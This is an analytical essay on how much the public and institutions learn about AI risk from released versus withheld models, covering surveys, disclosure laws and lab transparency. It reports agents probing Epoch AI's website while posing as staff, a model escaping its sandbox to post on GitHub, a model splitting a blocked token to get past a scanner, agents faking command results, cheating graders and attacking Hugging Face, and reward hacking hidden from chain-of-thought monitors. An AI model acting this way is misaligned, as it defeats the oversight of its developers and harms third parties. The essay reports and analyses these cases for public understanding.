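Most of the newly worried people had probably never used ChatGPT. Pew found that only 18 per cent of American adults had done so by July 2023. For users alone to account for the 14-point rise, almost four in five of them would have had to become more concerned than excited, with nobody switching the other way. The release may still have caused the worry indirectly, since the journalists whose stories people read had tried the product. By 2025 about 34 per cent of adults had used ChatGPT, but the share who were more concerned than excited had fallen slightly since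 2023, to 50 per cent.

Pew's question also doesn't separate different risks, so someone who fears losing a job to AI would give the same answer as someone who fears human extinction.

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called on labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, which compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. These executives had seen their own unreleased models and did not need ChatGPT to learn about the risk. Their signatures are better evidence that extinction had become easier to discuss in public than that released models had taught them about it.

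Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind these systems, left Google that spring to speak more freely about the dangers. He told *Wired* that two things had alarmed him, one of which was that Google's language model PaLM clearly explained a joke he had just made up. Using the model had affected him in a way that reading about it had not. But PaLM was not a consumer product, and Google had opened it to outside developers only that March.

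News coverage of AI grew too, though much of it was about topics other than risk. Lu Xian and colleagues analysed 24,827 articles on generative AI published between 2018 and late 2023 and found that coverage surged around major product developments and policy debates. The tone was mostly neutral to positive, and business was one of the main topics.

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023. The researchers' estimate of when machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. But their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe loss of human control, was 5 per cent in both surveys.

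None of these figures can isolate the effect of ChatGPT, because the release of GPT-4, Microsoft's launch of Bing Chat, Hinton's resignation and both open letters all came between Pew's December and August surveys. ChatGPT probably led to much of this, since Microsoft and its rivals hurried to respond to it. A model can also get attention without general release: governments and newspapers reacted to Mythos Preview even though hardly anyone could use it.

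Institutions learned from the released product. New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks in January 2023, mostly over fears of cheating, and dropped the ban in May. The schools probably learned more from four months with a real chatbot than they would have from a system card. Cheating is unusually easy to learn about this way, because teachers encounter it every week and a school can reverse a bad policy.

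### What outside researchers found

Researchers can learn more from a model than ordinary users can, because they can design experiments. For example, Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, gave an impossible task to agents running on Gemini 4 Argon, which Google launched in October 2026. The agents had to obtain the official answers to questions that did not exist in FrontierMath, a mathematics test. The company told them never to give up and left the API's safeguards on.

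The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026) that about 40 of the agents began probing Epoch AI's real website for administrator passwords and test records. They sent 487 messages over three hours, some while posing as Epoch AI staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents recognised the copy and got back to the real one.

Google had looked for behaviour of this general kind. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on cheating and overreach. But Trajectory Labs could choose its own task and publish an embarrassing answer. It learned what the model might do under extreme instructions, though not how often the model would do it for a customer making an ordinary request. The test also burdened Epoch AI, because Trajectory Labs did not tell it about the attacks until the next morning.

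Researchers can also discover things about a released model long after its launch. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of short posts on LessWrong (Cheng, 2026), gives the example of Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nobody knew at launch that the model was very good at controlling its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Researchers discovered the ability only when they later built a test for it. Safety teams read a model's chain of thought for signs of bad intentions, and a model that can control it could leave those signs out.

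Keeping a model available lets people run tests invented months after launch, which an evaluator with a week of pre-launch access can't do. But both discoveries came from specialists using an API, and a lab could give such people the same access to a withheld model. Specialists need the freedom to choose their own tests, enough time, and permission to publish. General release provides these more reliably than invited access, since the lab can choose whom to invite.

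### Learning from private use

In July 2026 OpenAI described in unusual detail how it had learned about a model's faults without releasing the model. The model could work on one problem for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. While using it, OpenAI's staff saw it misbehave in ways that the company's tests had not predicted.

In one case, staff asked the model to speed up the training of a small language model and to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. The model instead followed the public benchmark's instructions, which were to post on the code-sharing site GitHub. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted its work publicly. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle.

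In another case, the model was trying to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner spotted a password-like token and blocked the model, so the model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them while the program was running. Each step could look harmless on its own, so a safeguard that approved actions one at a time would miss the plan.

While access was paused, OpenAI built a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

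This supports OpenAI's belief that labs learn from use, since real work exposed faults that laboratory tests had missed. But all the users were inside the company, so finding these faults did not require public use. Private use also had an advantage, because OpenAI could inspect entire sessions and shut them down.

Before OpenAI took down the model's GitHub post, several participants had noticed the new training method and used it to set records. They could not tell from the method that a model had escaped its sandbox to publish it, and could learn that only from OpenAI.

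Private use is limited by its scale. If a fault appears once in a million conversations, 200 employees who each hold 50 conversations a day will come across it about once every 100 days. A product with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 100 cases daily. General release therefore reveals many more examples of rare faults, provided that users recognise them and someone collects the reports.

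### A training problem that no user could have found

In October 2026 Google disclosed a problem that people would not have discovered by talking to Gemini 4 Argon. The model's safety report, which Cheng quotes, estimates what happens when a lab lets a model's written reasoning affect its rewards in training.

Labs train models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks. Sometimes a model finds a way to earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a coding model might alter the test its program is supposed to pass. If a lab penalises a model whenever it writes about such a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by doing the task properly or by taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

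To estimate the effect, Google analysed an existing small training run. According to figures Cheng quotes, hacking-related words became 61 per cent less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts early in training and, in line with the 26 per cent rise, 1,260 in an equal period at the end. It would have left 112 of the first group and 459 of the second unmentioned. A safety team that counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a fall from 888 to 801 and might have concluded that the model was becoming more honest.

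Google also looked at a comparable run with the view of the model's reasoning removed. In that run, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure on its reasoning caused the silence.

The affected run was not part of any model that Google sold, so no customer could have encountered it. Even if Google had released that model, users would have had only the final version and could not have compared it with earlier versions or with the second run. Yet anyone can understand the finding from a few numbers, which Google could have published without releasing Gemini 4 Argon.

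Other companies had put models' reasoning under this kind of pressure by accident. OpenAI disclosed that the systems that scored some of its recent models during training could read the models' reasoning. OpenAI's analysis suggested that this had done little harm, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees. The reviewer adds that Anthropic had done the same with several models, including Mythos and Opus 4.6. Customers had used Opus 4.6 for months, but they could not have learned from talking to it what its graders saw during training.

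The disclosures also sharpened the debate. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critic's post, argues that such mistakes can badly distort the tests labs use to judge risk and perhaps to decide when to pause. The critic needed Anthropic's admissions to make this argument but did not need to use the models.

### What public use shows, and what it hides

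Ordinary users report many faults. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. About 43 per cent involve overeager agents, which did more than the user asked, and 17 per cent involve destructive actions. Most of the damage was slight, but 121 reports describe severe or irreversible harm. A language model sorted the reports, and nobody has verified the incidents. The collection also can't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many tasks they completed without trouble.

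Only 15 of the reports concern backdoors, which are secret ways into a program that an agent has written. Agents may rarely create them, but the count could also be low because users, who notice a deleted folder at once, may never notice a backdoor.

Safeguards conceal other dangers. When Google launched Gemini 4 Argon, it gave selected security professionals a version without the usual restrictions, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. Google said the model had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use around the world. A customer whose version refuses to discuss such flaws might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model has little ability to find them. A release can therefore make people less worried about an ability than they should be.

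Open weights would remove this obstacle for both users and attackers. But OpenAI's approach to learning from use depends on being able to pause or withdraw a model when something goes wrong, which is impossible with open weights. Releasing the weights would therefore teach the public the most about a dangerous ability, but leave the least room to respond to it.

How much the public can learn from using a model depends on the risk:

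| Risk | What public use teaches | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent errors and overeager agents | A lot | Users see the damage and can compare experiences |
| Cheating, spam and other everyday misuse | A lot | Schools and websites have to deal with it directly |
| Weak safeguards | A lot | Many people try to get round them |
| Help with hacking or weapons | Little | Few users have the expertise to judge it, and safeguards block most attempts |
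| Successful deception | Little | The user does not notice |
| Errors in training | Almost nothing | The evidence is in the lab's records |

Labs have mostly withheld models because of risks in the lower half of this table. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it was worried about hacking, and most customers would have learned little about that risk from a version with strong safeguards. GPT-6.1 Astra is a mixed case because its users would soon have noticed it exceeding its instructions, but might not have noticed it deceiving them about what it had done.

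## Models the public is not told about

People could argue about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI had told them it existed. A lab can also finish a model, use it inside the company and tell nobody. Outsiders then can't ask for the model's test results or question the lab's reasons for withholding it. Even if a lab announces only that a model is too dangerous to release, outsiders have a claim they can dispute.

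The public knows more about some unreleased models than others. In 2022 the public knew nothing about the first Claude, which Anthropic was using for research. Mills reports that by November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude. From the proof, people could tell that this model existed and was extraordinarily good at mathematics, but not whether it followed instructions or tried to get round its safeguards.

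Most models go unannounced while the lab tests them, and nobody expects a lab to announce every experimental version. Not announcing a model matters more when the lab relies on it every day. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents that staff used interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. These figures cover all the company's agents, including those running on publicly available models, but they show how much work a lab could get from a model before releasing it.

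### Why safer labs might speak first

An argument from economics suggests that a developer's silence about a model should not last. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), explained that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods will usually do so, because once the sellers of the best goods have done it, buyers become suspicious of those who stay silent.

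Suppose three labs each have an unreleased model. The chance that its model will cause a serious accident within a year is 1 per cent at the low-risk lab, 6 per cent at the medium-risk lab and 8 per cent at the high-risk lab. Outsiders know these three figures but not which lab has which. Each lab wants to look as safe as possible and can prove its own figure without effort or expense.

1. If all three are silent, outsiders assume the average risk, 5 per cent, for each of them. The low-risk lab publishes its figure, because it would rather people believed 1 per cent than 5.
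2. Outsiders now know that the two silent labs have risks of 6 and 8 per cent, so they assume 7 per cent for each. The medium-risk lab was better off silent when people assumed 5 per cent, but now it publishes too.
3. Only the high-risk lab is still silent, so outsiders know that its risk is 8 per cent.

Everyone ends up fully informed, although nobody forced the labs to publish anything.

The argument fails if the labs can't prove their figures. The high-risk lab could then also claim a risk of 1 per cent. Outsiders would have to ignore all such claims and go back to assuming 5 per cent for every lab, and the low-risk lab would gain nothing by telling the truth. Outside evaluation can catch a lab's mistakes, and it also gives the safer labs a reason to publish, since people will be able to believe their figures.

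The argument also fails if outsiders don't know which labs have a model. Suppose three of six labs have no unreleased model, and the other three have the models described above. After the low-risk lab publishes its figure, the five silent labs have risks of 0, 0, 0, 6 and 8 per cent. Outsiders who can't tell them apart will assume the average, 2.8 per cent, for each. The medium-risk lab would look more than twice as dangerous if it admitted to 6 per cent, so it stays silent, and so does the high-risk lab. The labs with no unreleased model would like to show that they have none, but this is hard to prove.

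If outsiders never consider that a lab might have a secret model, even the low-risk lab will keep quiet, because publishing would raise its apparent risk from zero to 1 per cent.

Real labs may also have legitimate reasons for silence, such as keeping test results from attackers or rivals who would benefit from them. So even when people know that a model exists and could check any claims the lab made about it, they shouldn't assume the worst if the lab says nothing.

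### What staff told Axios

On 24 November 2026, Mills reported on the news site Axios about a debate that Anthropic and OpenAI had been having in private. More than two dozen sources said that many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful models could be released safely, and that these models had become difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests.

The sources gave two technical reasons: more capable models are better at reward hacking, and the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher expected that models smarter than people could trick them.

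Some staff thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. A third possibility was to keep the best models inside the companies and sell products built on them for science, business and other fields. Some employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can*, notes that neither company had announced any plan to end public releases permanently.

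OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. According to Faisal, OpenAI had already said in a safety report on 18 November that it had postponed releases, and had paused training to improve security. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models. It added that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Six days later, Amodei announced the delay that investors and forecasters later discussed.

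Anthropic's point about internal models is correct, and it strengthens the case for telling the public about them. Withholding a model stops customers from misusing it, but thieves could still steal it, and it could still act against its developers' wishes. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were unreleased. Hugging Face had not accepted their risks as a customer would, and it could not have prepared for models it didn't know about. People outside the lab have an interest in knowing about an internal model that can harm them, even if they will never be able to use it.

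In their replies, as Mills reports them, neither company identified the models or said what had happened in the tests, so readers had to rely on anonymous sources. It is unlikely that two dozen sources all invented the same debate, but worried employees are more likely to talk to a journalist than contented ones. Even 30 sources, all from Anthropic, would amount to only about 2 per cent of the 1,334 employees who answered a company survey in August. The article is good evidence that the debate was happening but weak evidence of how many employees were on each side.

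The description "difficult, if not impossible, to contain" is also weak evidence of how dangerous the models were. It could apply to a model that escapes from a well-built test environment every time, or to one that escaped twice because someone misconfigured the environment. Engineers at either company could presumably check which was true, but readers could not, so they would have found it hard to judge whether the employees who wanted to stop training were right.

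Still, the article came early enough to be useful, because neither company had decided to keep its best models internal, and legislators, customers and investors had time to object. It also removed one obstacle to the economists' argument, because people now knew that both companies had powerful unreleased models. In the six-lab example, outsiders who learned which labs had models would raise their estimate for the two silent ones from 2.8 to 7 per cent, and the medium-risk lab would have a reason to publish. But the article did not help outsiders check what a lab published.

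The public cannot count on learning about the next such debate from a journalist, who would have to persuade enough employees to risk their jobs by talking. When the news comes out this way, the companies also lose the chance to explain themselves first. If Anthropic or OpenAI had described the debate publicly, it could have included test results that its employees had no right to share.

### How far apart are expectations?

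If labs know much more than the public does, their staff might see AI differently. Anthropic tested this in August 2026 by asking its employees and American adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, and a Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026), describes the samples in detail. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults online, and 1,334 employees from every department answered an internal poll.

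One question listed eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and asked when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional. The two groups gave similar answers about what AI could already do. They disagreed much more about the future:

| | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
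| Average share of their own working hours they expect AI to be able to cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Think AI could handle 80% or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% | More than half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% | 59% |

The second and third rows include only Americans with jobs, and the last only those who use AI at work.

The public's answers are less settled than the table suggests. Between 12 and 21 per cent of the adults chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers excluded them from the percentages. Including them lowers the share who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 from 39 per cent to about 31 to 34 per cent. Employees had no "don't know" option, though they could skip questions. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults, the 39 per cent figure had risen to 44 per cent.

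Employees expected more, but they did not have a much higher opinion of what AI could do in August. This suggests that the groups disagreed mostly about how fast AI would improve, and that having seen secret models was not the main reason employees expected more. But employees may have had only public models in mind when they answered the question about August, in which case we can learn little about secret models from the agreement.

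There are several possible reasons for that. Employees use AI more intensively and, as the last row of the table shows, already save more time with it. They see a series of new models before anyone else, so they may have a better sense of the pace of progress. People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company, and employees who own shares in one have a reason to hope for rapid progress. The researchers favour the explanation that the two groups have had different experiences of AI. They point out that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, so the groups seem to reason about jobs similarly.

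Researchers could test how much knowledge of unreleased models matters by asking the same questions of people outside the labs who use released models as heavily as Anthropic's staff do. If these users agreed with the staff, experience with AI would be enough to explain the gap between the staff and the public. If they agreed with the public, knowledge of unreleased models or the kind of people who join labs would be more likely explanations.

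The survey also covered abilities and jobs rather than accidents or loss of control, so it doesn't measure how far employees and the public disagree about danger. Even if both groups agreed that an AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery would be risky, about half of the public would see less reason to hurry, because they don't expect such an AI by 2030. An employee who thinks it is nearly certain by then would find the same safety rules much more urgent. Debates about AI risk can stall when people mistake this difference in forecasts for a disagreement about values.

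### The launch of GPT-5.6

A lab can announce a model while the reasons for restricting it stay secret. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most powerful model, but at first offered it only to a small group of customers. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the Trump administration had asked for the restriction. OpenAI gave the government the names of customers it wanted to include, and the government responded.

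OpenAI told the public a fair amount about Sol. It said the model had improved most at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities but had not reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, Sol had found the beginnings of an exploit but had not produced a working one. OpenAI also said it had agreed to the request because it thought this was the best way to reach a wider release within weeks, and that it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default".

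So OpenAI did not consider the model too dangerous by its own standard, but the government still wanted to limit access, and the public could not tell why. Officials might have found something OpenAI had missed, seen the same results and been more cautious, or had a reason unrelated to this model. Each explanation would call for a different response from the public, since the first would suggest that OpenAI's tests were inadequate, and the last that the government was misusing its influence.

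The government had now restricted a leading lab's best models twice in a month. In early June the Commerce Department had imposed export controls that barred foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic disputed the order but took the models offline. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, complained of an informal system with "no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power or public transparency". Critics also worried that the government could favour some companies over others, and that companies it turned down would have no way to appeal.

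People were still confused about the process in July. CSET's *How did the government decide OpenAI’s frontier model was safe to release?* (2026) describes a TechCrunch article about how little the government had disclosed about how it evaluated and approved both Sol and Anthropic's Fable. If people don't know which tests a model passed, a decision to allow its release can be as hard to assess as a decision to prevent it, and official approval gives them little more to go on than the developer's own assurance.

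The government may have had good reasons for some secrecy. Publishing exactly which hacking skills worry officials could show foreign intelligence services where American defences are weak. But it could still have published the general criteria for approval, who applies them and how a company can appeal.

### What labs have to report

Governments can require labs to disclose information they would otherwise keep private. California has gone further than most with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

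These large developers have to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. It has to cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will evade the lab's oversight, and how the lab protects the weights of unreleased models from theft. Anyone can therefore read how a lab says it will handle an internal model, but the lab doesn't have to disclose in the framework which internal models it has or how they have behaved.

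A lab has to publish a transparency report on a model only when it deploys the model, meaning that it makes it available for others to use, copy or modify. A large developer's report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders were involved. Giving a model to someone mainly to evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. The restricted access that Anthropic gave its partners to Mythos Preview probably does count, because they were using the model to find flaws in their own software. But a lab that uses a model only internally doesn't have to publish a report on it, however much it relies on the model.

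A large AI developer has to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Only staff with a specific need to know may see these summaries, and the public cannot get them through a records request.

Labs must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them, including incidents involving internal models, but the definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving the lab to get around its controls counts if this happens outside a test and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1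 billion in damage. In July, OpenAI described an internal model that disguised a blocked password-like token. That behavior may well not have qualified as a critical safety incident.

Labs that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI report a high-risk model's dangers and safeguards to the EU's AI Office when they put the model on the European market. They have to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce those risks. These requirements would mostly not apply to a model that a lab uses only for its own research and never markets. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts the EU's disclosures, which go directly to regulators, with the public reports that California requires.

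The US government asks developers to cooperate voluntarily instead. According to the accounting firm EY, several leading developers agreed in May 2026 to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to their models before release. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order to extend this kind of arrangement (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). The order encourages but does not require early access, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that it expressly rules out creating a mandatory licensing system.

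Under the order, a lab may ask officials whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model" and let them examine it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* adds that confidentiality and nondisclosure protections apply to this access. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that officials will use a classified process to measure models' hacking ability and decide which ones are covered. The timetable is of little use for a model a lab never intends to release, because that model has no launch date to count back from.

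| Rule | Does it cover a purely internal model? | Who sees the information? |
|---|---|---|
| California: risk framework | Yes, but only in general terms | Everyone |
| California: transparency report | No | Everyone |
| California: summaries of internal risk | Yes, usually every three months | A few state officials |
| California: critical safety incidents | Yes, if serious enough | State officials; anonymised public summary from 2027 |
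| EU code of practice | Mostly not, unless the lab markets it | EU officials; sometimes a public summary |
| US executive order | Only if the lab volunteers | Federal officials |

SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This makes a lab's safety claims more credible when it can't prove them, because a high-risk lab that claimed to be safe would be breaking the law. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of the revenue of any company large enough to face it. Someone also has to discover the false statement, and most of the evidence about an internal model is inside the lab.

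Employees could supply that evidence. The law protects staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues. It does not cover reports to journalists, so it would not have protected employees for what they told Mills, although other laws might have.

California's legislators justified keeping these reports confidential by finding that they could contain information that threatens public safety or makes it harder to respond to an incident. Labs may also be more open with officials if they know rivals and reporters won't read the reports. And officials who learn of a danger can act on it without a public debate.

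The disadvantage is that people outside government still can't discuss what the officials know. In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Ball and fellow AI governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argue that deliberative regulation is impossible if the public and even many experts have no idea what labs are building. Confidential reports also don't reach many of the people who write the rules. SB 53 allows officials to send the state legislature incident reports and employees' warnings, but has no provision for sending the quarterly summaries of internal risk. The annual public reports that begin in 2027 will cover incidents and employees' warnings, with names removed and cases grouped together. If a lab assesses an internal model as dangerous but nothing has gone wrong yet, neither the model nor the assessment has to appear in the public reports.

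## What a lab can share without releasing the model

Labs can disclose more than the law requires. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI let outsiders read the records of agents that had broken into another company, and both OpenAI and Anthropic published training measurements that AI companies usually keep secret. People could discuss all of this without access to the models.

A lab has roughly seven kinds of information to offer:

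| Information | Public question it helps answer | Who can check it | What it may expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results and conditions | What can the model do, and how reliably? | Evaluators with access to the model | Which attacks are worth trying |
| Sample outputs | What does its work look like? | Anyone can read them, but only an auditor can confirm how the lab chose them | Harmful content or private data |
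| Training data, methods and computing power | What may it have learned, and how soon could others build one? | Auditors with access to the lab's records | The lab's most valuable trade secrets |
| Measures of progress in training | Are models improving faster than before? | Auditors | How far ahead the lab is |
| Records of failures and incidents | How does the model misbehave, and how often? | Investigators with access to the logs | Attack methods and weak points in safeguards |
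| Figures on internal use | How much does the lab rely on the model? | Auditors and employees | How much AI speeds up the lab's research |
| Reasons and thresholds for the decision | Why did the lab withhold it, and what would change its mind? | Anyone, if the lab also publishes the results | Very little |

### Test results and samples

A success rate means little unless the lab also explains how it ran the test. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 10 per cent of its attempts. If the lab gives it ten independent attempts and counts any success, the rate rises to about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65). The 10 per cent figure is the relevant one for a company whose alarms would stop an attacker after one failed attempt, but the 65 per cent figure is more relevant if attackers can keep trying. The cost of each attempt also matters, because it determines how many an attacker can afford.

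The lab should also state whether safeguards were on during each test, because a test with them on measures what a customer could do, while a test with them off measures what a thief could do with the stolen weights. Comparisons with earlier models, ordinary software and skilled people show how much the new model adds. Anthropic's first account of Mythos Preview lacked false-alarm rates and a comparison with ordinary security tools, and people argued about both for months.

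Attackers can learn from published results which tasks are worth trying, but not how to do them. The exact test questions should usually stay private, because later models may learn the answers in training, which would make the test useless.

A lab can share hand-picked or random sample outputs, and it should label which they are. Hand-picked samples show the best or worst that a model can do. They help readers judge the risk of misuse, since a propagandist would also pick the best output. Random samples show what the model usually does. If a lab publishes 300 random outputs and none contains a certain fault, readers can be about 95 per cent confident that the fault occurs in fewer than 1 per cent of outputs. If the rate were 1 per cent, all 300 outputs would be free of the fault only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). This calculation is not valid if someone at the lab has replaced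 bad outputs.

### Training data, methods and computing power

Rivals would most like to know a lab's exact mixture of training data and its training methods. The public needs much less detail, though it helps to know what types of data the lab used, whether that data included the test questions, and whether training gave the model an incentive to hide its reasoning, as in the run that Google disclosed with Gemini 4 Argon.

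The computing power used to train a model gives a rough idea of how soon others could build a similar one, and a rounded figure is enough for that. A precise figure helps rivals more, especially if the lab also publishes how well the model learned, because they can then work out how efficient the lab's methods are.

An outsider can sometimes report a conclusion about these secrets without revealing them. METR, an independent evaluator, studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models in 2026. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of a recent acceleration. People can use that conclusion without knowing how many processors Anthropic has.

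### Measures of progress in training

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Researchers measure its progress with a number called the loss, or log-perplexity, which falls as the predictions improve:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published this number for a series of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37 per cent, GPT-4 gave it 40 per cent, and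 the third model gave it 47 per cent.

These numbers were evidence on whether pretraining had stopped producing better models, which people had been arguing about with little data from the leading labs. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed them as confirmation that pretraining was still producing better models.

Two days after Pachocki's post, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the data for METR. It found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI would have needed almost three years to get from 0.76 to 0.70 at the old rate, but would need less than five months at the new one.

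A LessWrong user offered a less alarming explanation in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026). gw argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the loss may fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up. If it keeps falling at the new rate through 2027, gw's explanation will be harder to believe. Neither gw nor METR needed to use the models to debate this, and future figures can help settle it.

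The loss is still an incomplete measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it covers only pretraining, and that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all of the company's progress between the two came from later stages of training. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss values.

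OpenAI measured the loss on code from its private codebase, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. This also protects OpenAI somewhat, because rivals can't score their own models on the same code. Pachocki admitted the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this. He proposed that labs agree on limits based on loss and other measures, and that each lab promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

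Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own figures. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, did so in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. OpenAI's disclosure had led Anthropic to disclose similar data within two weeks, and the two companies were now publicly discussing how to measure progress.

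### Records of failures and incidents

OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. People at first believed that only one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI then let staff from the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research read about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their written reasoning.

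*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had been using an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on a hacking test, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents most often joined to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. More than 96 transcripts contained command results that the agents had deliberately faked, but the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

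OpenAI's customers could not have discovered any of this, because the evidence was in the company's logs and the main model involved was internal. The remedy depends on the agents' motive. If agents attack a company to get a better score, labs need to look at how their tests and training reward cheating. Agents whose goal was to harm the company would be a different problem.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the company's planned remedies. Nearly all of the data came from 7 to 13 July, so the public learned much less about what happened before and after that week. OpenAI had separately disclosed that agents had been using such message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July.

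An investigation of one incident also can't show how often agents misbehave. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. If a company also published how many tasks its agents had carried out, people could calculate the rate of incidents.

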